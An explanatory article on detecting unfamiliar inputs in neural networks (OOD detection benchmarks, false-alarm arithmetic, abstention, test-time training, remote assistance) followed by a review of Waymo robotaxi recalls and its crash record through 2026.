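Outside its training range, a ReLU network continues a curve as a straight line, and its logits also change linearly. Suppose the logit for "car" grows by 2 per unit of distance in some direction away from the data, and the logit for "pedestrian" grows by 1. The probability of "car" is then 73% at a distance of 1, 99.3% at 5 and 99.995% at 10. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a very mild condition, confidence approaches 100% this way in almost every direction. The energy does not help in this example, because a rising logit makes the input look more familiar.

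Pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far an image can be from the data, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues still constructed noise images that networks classified with high confidence. Training the networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise greatly reduced this overconfidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class that becomes the most probable one far from the data.

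A network may also fail to recognise an unfamiliar case that resembles familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could be used to identify dogs as a new class. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's features for cats and dogs overlapped because it could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs.

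Familiar images can also be ambiguous, for instance when they show several objects. A detector that relies on the classifier's uncertainty will flag many of them as unfamiliar, although they come from the training distribution. Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the label and unfamiliarity are different quantities. In their tests of 14 image networks, scores based on logits missed on average over 60% of unfamiliar images at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

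A classifier can be trained with an additional class for "anything else", but that class only covers things similar to its examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the additional class. It correctly flagged bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice. The developer therefore again needs to know roughly what will turn up.

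### When detection can be learned at all

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether enough familiar data would produce a good detector. They call detection learnable if some training method approaches the best available detector as it gets more familiar examples, whichever of the allowed unfamiliar distributions it meets. They proved that no method can do this if every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is allowed.

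One obstacle to recognising unfamiliar cases is that they can overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a rider on an e-scooter, seen from the front, can produce exactly the same image as a pedestrian. The detector should accept such images if most of them show pedestrians once the system is in use, and raise an alarm if most show e-scooters. Recordings made before e-scooters existed are the same in both situations, so no method that learns only from them can be right in both.

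Detecting unfamiliar cases can be impossible to learn even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. A finite set of examples leaves gaps, and a gap could contain either familiar cases that nobody has recorded yet or unfamiliar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this obstacle remains even if the detector can be any function.

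They also found a way around it that works when every unfamiliar case is more than some known distance τ from all familiar ones. The detector accepts anything within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar case, and false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the familiar region. Nearest-neighbour detectors work in a similar way, so this result may explain why they often succeed. But the developer has to measure distance in a space where the gap exists, and there was no such gap in the features of the network that had never learned about dogs.

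Fang and colleagues similarly conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style, but that developers shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

### Detectors on almonds, brain scans and photographs

Recent benchmarks support that warning. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed 444 kinds of object as they fell through a prototype industrial sorting machine. They trained networks on tasks such as telling types of almond apart, then tested 22 detectors on other foods and non-food items such as glass and stones. The networks classified familiar items correctly 93% to 96% of the time.

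The best detector, GRAM, checks whether features at several layers of the network are correlated in the usual way. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it missed 55% of the unfamiliar foods and 37% of the non-food items. Its AUC for non-food items was 0.94, so a detector with a high AUC can still have a miss rate that would be unacceptable in a food factory. On one almond task, GRAM missed 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts, even at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

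The same researchers later compared 23 detectors on three kinds of image. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, report these average AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Detector | Everyday photographs | Medical images | Industrial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Energy | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
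| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| GRAM | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| PRISM | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

On the wheat task, the energy score had an AUC of 0.26, so it usually rated unfamiliar items as more familiar than wheat. PRISM, the researchers' own method, combines features from early and late layers and adds less than 1% to the running time in batches of at least 16 images. Its consistency is promising, but other groups have yet to confirm it. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), which tested 24 detectors on medical images, also warns against choosing a detector by its results on everyday photographs.

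A self-driving car must also detect an object before it can judge whether the object is unfamiliar. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that a common way of scoring object detectors counts only the objects that the detector reported, so an unfamiliar object that the detector missed doesn't lower the score.

### Ten thousand alarms for a thousand cases

Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, 0.1% of which involve something unfamiliar, and its detector catches 95% of these with a false-alarm rate of 1%:

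- unfamiliar cases: 1,000 × 95% = 950 real alarms, with 50 cases missed
- familiar cases: 999,000 × 1% = 9,990 false alarms

The system raises 10,940 alarms, and fewer than one in eleven is real. The next table repeats the calculation with the miss rates of GRAM and of a detector based on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that the CLIP detector missed 60.9% of the images in a set similar to its familiar photographs and 18.2% of those in a set of textures.

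| Detector and unfamiliar cases | False alarms | Real alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical detector | 9,990 | 950 | 50 |
| GRAM, other foods | 9,990 | 454 | 546 |
| GRAM, non-food items | 9,990 | 631 | 369 |
| CLIP detector, similar photographs | 49,950 | 391 | 609 |
| CLIP detector, textures | 49,950 | 818 | 182 |

If a car made ten decisions per second, a million would take about 28 hours, and the hypothetical detector would raise an alarm every nine seconds on average. The alarms would come in bursts, because consecutive camera images are similar. A car still couldn't stop for each burst, so the first response has to be minor, such as slowing down a little or running a second check.

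A second check would help a great deal if it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent. It would leave about 100 false alarms and 902 correct ones, but would miss 98 unfamiliar cases instead of 50. However, it is hard to get independent errors from two scores produced by the same network. Li and colleagues found that combining feature distance with class probability didn't consistently beat using either alone, partly because both fail when the features overlap.

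### Choosing when not to answer

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its estimated risk of error is below a threshold, and otherwise abstains. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk as the error rate among those answers. If a system answers 900 of 1,000 cases and gets 9 wrong, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 1%.

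The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with abstaining. If a wrong answer does 100 times as much harm as a request for help, the system should abstain whenever the probability of error exceeds 1%. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces this rule to Chow's work in 1970. It also cites a 2017 experiment by Geifman and El-Yaniv, in which an image classifier answered 60% of ImageNet cases and had the right label among its top five guesses for 98% of those it answered.

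The rule depends on accurate error probabilities, and distribution shift makes these less reliable. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) compared selective classifiers with an ideal one that abstains on every case it would get wrong before abstaining on any it would get right. As the researchers distorted the test images more severely, abstention became more necessary, but the selective classifiers fell further short of the ideal and increasingly answered cases they should have declined.

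Developers can also estimate a model's accuracy on a batch of new cases, which could help them spot a city or hospital where it performs poorly. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods of doing this on 29 datasets that differed from the models' training data. The methods worked for some differences, such as artificial image distortions, but not for all those that occur in real data.

### Reasoning before acting

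A system that has recognised an unfamiliar case can spend more computing time on it. Some driving models describe the scene and the likely hazards in words before they choose a path. This could let a model use knowledge from pretraining that is missing from its driving data, for instance that a rider who has just fallen off a motorcycle may not be able to move out of the way.

The evidence from puzzles is good, since OpenAI's o3 did clearly better on the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles when it had far more computing power. In robotics, the model that Tang and colleagues trained to reason before each movement did far better than π0.5 on new tasks in familiar scenes, but the two models also differed in other ways.

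In driving, the car's movements must also match the model's reasoning. A model could write that the car should give way and still plan a path in which it doesn't. The 2026 paper that counted night scenes as long-tail data states this problem in its title, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*.

Reasoning also takes time. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 m in one second and needs about the same distance to brake on a dry road, so one second of reasoning before braking roughly doubles its stopping distance. A safer design lets a fast planner start braking while a slower model works out what to do next. Some of the benefit of reasoning may come without this delay, since Huang and colleagues' planner improved when its training data included explanations, even though it generated none while driving.

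### Updating the model on the spot

Test-time training briefly updates the model on the case at hand before it answers. The case has no correct answer attached, so the update needs another source of feedback. One option is to rotate the new image and train the network to identify the rotation. This adjusts the early layers to conditions such as fog, and the layers that recognise objects then receive the adjusted features.

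ARC puzzles suit this approach better than driving because each one comes with a few solved examples. Vakde's small network trained on those examples and on other puzzles. Its score shows that such training can take little compute, but not how much the examples from the test puzzles contributed. An hour and a half of training is acceptable for a puzzle, but a car approaching an obstacle has to respond much sooner.

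A shorter update can still be too slow. One training step takes roughly as much computation as three ordinary predictions. If a prediction takes 50 milliseconds, ten steps take 1.5 seconds. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 21 m. The method seems better suited to conditions that last, such as fog or a new camera, than to sudden events.

The update can also make the model worse. If a model mistakes ice for water and then trains to become more confident in its own answers, it will become more confident in that mistake. One image is also a narrow training set, so training on it could distort features the model needs for other cases. *SHIFT-JEV* guards against this by accepting an update only if it improves accuracy on the new kind of data without reducing it on earlier kinds. That check requires labelled examples, which arrive after the model has had to deal with the new conditions.

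### Asking a person or stopping safely

A system can also hand the decision to a person. A medical classifier can refer an unusual scan to a doctor, who may have hours to look at it. A robotaxi can ask a remote human assistant how to proceed, but it has to stay safe while it waits, usually by slowing down or stopping.

There is little public evidence of how often robotaxis need this help. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often remote staff intervene, and all of them refused to say. The delay in the connection varied widely, and each company set its own limit for an unsafe delay. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 m during a half-second delay, before the remote worker has begun to think.

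The person must also understand the scene from a few camera views and the car's question. If the car's software has missed an object, the question won't mention it. If ten out of eleven requests are false alarms, the person may look less carefully at the next one. People can also give a wrong answer, as when a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a school bus did not have its signals on.

Staffing is another limit. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 asks for help once an hour on average, and each request takes two minutes, about 100 requests will be in progress at a time. If the requests are independent, that number typically varies by about 10 either way, so 130 assistants will be enough more than 99% of the time.

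Now suppose a power cut switches off the traffic lights and 1,000 cars ask for help at once. The 130 assistants can handle them only in batches, so the last cars wait about 14 minutes, even if no other car needs help. The calculation for normal days fails because all the requests have the same cause. Doubling the staff would still leave some cars waiting for six minutes.

Stopping isn't always a safe default either. During a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of stalled Waymo cars blocked junctions and got in the way of emergency vehicles. A car therefore needs some responses that don't depend on a human answering, such as a rule for crossing when the traffic lights are off or a way to reach the kerb.

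### Staying where the system works

The simplest safeguard is to restrict the operating domain so that fewer unfamiliar cases arise. A company can exclude motorways, snow or whole districts until it has enough data on them. The car can check most of these limits with a map, a clock and a weather report, without relying on a neural network to detect unfamiliar cases.

A small restriction can remove a large share of the risk if rare cases are concentrated in certain conditions. Suppose heavy rain accounts for 1% of driving but a quarter of the rare cases. In the earlier example of a million cases, 1,000 of them rare, a company that suspended service in heavy rain would avoid 250 rare cases and give up only 10,000 cases in total. If the system fails in half of rare cases, that would prevent 125 failures.

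The restriction works only for conditions that the company can name and check in advance. It can't exclude a fallen rider or a new type of vehicle, which may appear on any permitted street. Conditions can also change during a trip, so a car that starts in dry weather needs a safe way to end the trip if heavy rain begins.

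## Robotaxis on unusual roads: failures, repairs and the overall record

Waymo's robotaxis already have the safeguards just described. They run in a restricted operating domain and can slow down, stop or ask a remote assistant when the software is unsure. They have still driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, and a power cut in San Francisco left many of them stuck.

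For three of these failures, the main evidence is a recall report. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to describe the defect and the repair to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo owns its whole fleet and makes these repairs by sending out new software, so the cars don't go back to a workshop. The reports describe what the cars did and sometimes which part of the software was responsible, but they contain nothing about training data, so any link between these failures and weak generalisation is an inference.

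### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on while the stop arm was still out. This was the first known case of a defect that affected 3,067 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December.

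Waymo traced the defect to two parts of its software. An older feature keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release in August 2025 introduced a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could judge that a car stopped for a school bus was holding up that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way.

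Getting out of a bus's way and waiting for a school bus are both good rules, and the fault lay in how they combined. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release, so its good record did not reveal the problem. The cars had evidently responded to the buses, since they slowed or stopped first. Waymo's explanation is therefore about which rule took priority, and nothing in it suggests that the company had too few recordings of school buses.

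NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving while students were traveling to and from school. Topka (2025) of NHTSA asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would do so.

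Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all affected cars with software that no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo's recall report lists 12 police citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Axios's *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. But the Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Another followed on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*.

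An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped for students in clear daylight, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

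The car had stopped correctly, so it apparently didn't repeat the mistake behind the recall. But it needed help with a question most people could answer at a glance, which suggests the software was unsure about a fairly ordinary bus. A person gave the wrong answer, and the software acted on it even though the stop arms were clearly visible. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, so this kind of failure isn't unique to robotaxis.

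In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the 2025 repair was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

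Without that total, it is hard to judge how much the repair helped. Suppose the cars illegally passed 20 buses in the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the repair, and 25 in the next 15 weeks. Most of the incidents would have happened after the repair, but the weekly average would have fallen from 2.5 to about 1.7. Still, NHTSA's finding shows that the repair did not end the illegal passes.

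Waymo's reply is compatible with that finding, because most of the later incidents could have happened before March. But citations are an incomplete measure. Schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 violations, about twice as many as the citations in the recall report, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same events. Schools were also closed for part of the time since March.

NHTSA wants to identify "the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. If the incidents after the 2025 update have several unrelated causes, the update will resemble the repairs in Koopman's heavy-tail example, which each remove one kind of surprise and leave the rest. If they share the original cause, the update was inadequate.

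### A power cut across San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo designed its software to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm their choice, and the outage produced so many at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Waymo then suspended the service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

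Workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and the stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* (2026). Both figures need confirmation because the article misreports the question that the remote assistant answered in Austin.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. Dark signals were therefore familiar, but having so many cars meet them at the same time was new. Tests of one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well, even if repeated a thousand times. To find the fault, testers would have had to simulate the whole fleet together with its human staff.

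In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculates about another way delays could have grown. Pictures he discusses show some robotaxis blocking others. If an assistant responds to a car that is stuck behind another one, the car can't act on the response and may have to request help again later. Someone would need to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. Smith also points out that if the power cut had disabled the wireless networks, no assistance would have reached the cars.

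Waymo describes its system as level 4, meaning it can reach a safe state without a human. Smith also argues that a car that simply pauses in an active traffic lane, which a human driver would not do, may belong in level 3, where the system can still require a person to step in.

Waymo's fix was to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also promised to improve its emergency plans. Fewer confirmation requests should mean shorter queues, but the cars will then make more of these decisions without confirmation. Waymo's post doesn't include figures for how often a request had prevented a mistake, so outsiders can't judge how much the change might reduce safety.

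### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. This happened during severe weather in San Antonio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid*. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and then drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) as slowing but not stopping for a potentially impassable flooded lane on higher-speed roads.

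The software detected the hazard but chose the wrong response, so a better detector of unfamiliar cases would not have helped. Waymo doesn't explain why the software chose wrongly. It may have given too much weight to the danger of being hit from behind when stopping on a fast road. That would explain why the defect concerns higher-speed roads, but this is a guess.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. But these restrictions don't change what a car does if it meets deep water on a road still open to it. When Waymo filed the report in May 2026, it was still developing the final repair.

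### Closed freeway lanes

By then, Waymo had extended its passenger service to freeways. Police1 reported that a rider could travel 45 miles from central San Francisco to San Jose's airport. This expansion exposed the cars to freeway construction zones, where crews close ramps and lanes with signs and cones.

In Phoenix, a Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a pre-planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to help the cars better recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

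In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two causes, which may have occurred together. The software put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, or it failed to recognise that it had reached a construction zone. Software that fails to recognise a construction zone may need more varied examples of cones and signs, whereas software that recognises the zone but enters it to avoid another hazard is ranking the dangers wrongly, as with the school buses. In describing Phoenix, Waymo mentions only a failure to recognise the closures. For the Bay Area, it gives both causes but doesn't say which applied to each of the seven cars.

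The repair addressed both faults and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

The problem came back between 1 October and 6 November, when eight cars failed to recognise freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to Tiền Phong's account of Waymo's filing, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo restricted the conditions in which its cars could drive on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving throughout the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo's new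 recall, filed on 19 November, covered 4,488 vehicles and did not yet include a final repair.

Of the four failures, this one gives the strongest reason to suspect weak generalisation. Waymo had updated the software specifically to recognise freeway construction zones, yet cars still missed some a few months later. A plausible explanation is that the update covered closures like those of the spring but not all the other ways a crew can close a lane. The evidence would be stronger if Waymo published how many closures its cars handled correctly, because eleven failures would mean the update had largely failed if the cars met 100 closures, but would be a much smaller problem if they met 100,000.

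### An officer hidden by traffic

The other November recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car. When the junction cleared, the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle. Tiền Phong reports that, according to Waymo's analysis, the software had not fully retained the officer's command while he was out of sight. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November and knows of no other collision with this cause.

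In world-model terms, the officer's command is part of the current state and remains in force even when he is out of sight. A system that relies mainly on what is visible can obey hand signals in nearly every recording and still fail when a lorry blocks its view of the officer.

A much older accident also involved lost information. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier movements with each change, which made her path much harder to predict. The software also did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was not watching the road.

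In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually right after a collision, but it was wrong here because she was under the car. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise has since lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a human operator.

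### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. On its safety page, Waymo compares how many crashes they had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table covers crashes that injured anyone, whoever was at fault. The totals are calculated from the published reduction of 841 crashes, or 82%, and include crash types not listed.

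| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving one vehicle only | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| All types | about 1,024 | about 183 |

Fewer crashes at intersections account for nearly half of the reduction. Rear-end crashes fell the least and now make up almost half of Waymo's total, but the table doesn't show how often the Waymo car hit someone else and how often it was hit.

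There were 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected. Luck could explain part of the difference, but a count this low would be very unlikely if the long-run average for this distance were above 9, which is still far below 58.

The advantage has also lasted as the fleet has grown. An earlier peer-reviewed study, summarised in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, covered 56 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The reduction was 92% at 170 million miles, according to Hawkins (2026) in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, and 94% at 220 million, according to Quartz (2026). The mileage totals overlap, so these results are not independent.

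Most of this research comes from Waymo, though the company did some of it with Swiss Re, a reinsurance company. Peer reviewers can check a method without repeating the work. But federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and the company publishes the report numbers behind each result so that others can redo the count.

### Objections to the human baseline

Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for an estimated 32% that are not reported to the police. This is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between places, so it may not fit San Francisco or Phoenix. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

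The benchmark is also an average over all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A passenger might prefer to compare a robotaxi with a careful taxi driver. If we assume that careful drivers have half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be about 64% below theirs. Waymo would lose this advantage only if careful drivers had less than about a fifth of the average rate.

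The comparison leaves out some harm. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police records count human-driven vehicles in the same way. Its total therefore excludes cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or makes another driver swerve into a wall. Waymo also marks a crash as "unknown" in the serious-injury category if it can't get the police report in time. With only three serious crashes counted, a few unknown cases could change the percentage noticeably.

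The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so it can't show how Waymo compares with people on the roads where its cars failed in construction zones. Analysts cited by Quartz also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

Deaths are too rare to compare separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that the rule of three requires.

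The crash totals also don't measure how well a car drove before a crash. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given that children were arriving at the school. A crash like this counts as one pedestrian crash whether or not a careful driver would have slowed down earlier.

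### Too little data on other operators

Official data do not yet allow a similar comparison for Waymo's competitors. Companies with permits to test automated vehicles in California drove just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). At the human benchmark rate used for Waymo, drivers would have about two serious-injury crashes in that distance. A company that drove only part of those miles could therefore have no such crashes and still be no safer than a human driver.

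More than half of the test miles had a safety driver who could take over before a mistake became a crash, so even a low crash rate would be weak evidence about the software alone. The California State Assembly paper gives a total of 927 crashes reported to NHTSA by all automated-vehicle companies in 12 months. Readers can't use that total to rank the companies without knowing each one's mileage and the severity of its crashes. When the paper appeared, Waymo was the only automated-vehicle company with a permit to deploy in California.

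### How a safer fleet can fail strangely

Many human crashes happen in ordinary situations to drivers who know what to do but look away, misjudge a gap or drive when they are tired. Software doesn't get tired and can watch every direction at once, so it can avoid many of these crashes, which make up most of the average crash rate. People have the advantage in unusual situations, where they can draw on general knowledge. For example, they know that an officer behind a lorry is still directing traffic, even if they have never seen it happen.

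These advantages differ greatly in size in the statistics. Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the human average. The incidents described here hardly affect that difference. Waymo's reports list no collisions for the recalled school-bus behaviour or the autumn freeway closures, and the collision after the officer's signal could add at most one injury crash.

But a behaviour can be unsafe even if it hasn't caused a collision. Eleven entries into closed lanes without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to about 24% per entry, even if the entries were independent. A better measure would compare how often robotaxis and human drivers make the same mistake per opportunity, such as the share of stopped school buses they pass illegally. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before it decided on the school-bus recall, but the recall report doesn't give them.

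Human drivers make some of these mistakes too. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin, and people also drive into floods. It is stranger for a car to wait at a junction for permission from another state, or to lose track of an officer because a vehicle has passed in front of him.

The failures can also come in clusters because the cars share their software. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may still read it correctly. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars made the same kind of mistake. Shared software is also why a recall usually covers all or much of the driverless fleet. The number of vehicles covered rose from 444 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) to 1,212 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) and 4,488 in November 2026.

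Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo took 12 days to change how 3,067 cars behaved around school buses, and nobody could retrain that many human drivers so quickly. But the speed is valuable only if the repair also covers the next variation of the problem, which it didn't on freeways. California's ban applies only to freeways, so Waymo's cars can still use the city streets where the company built its crash record.
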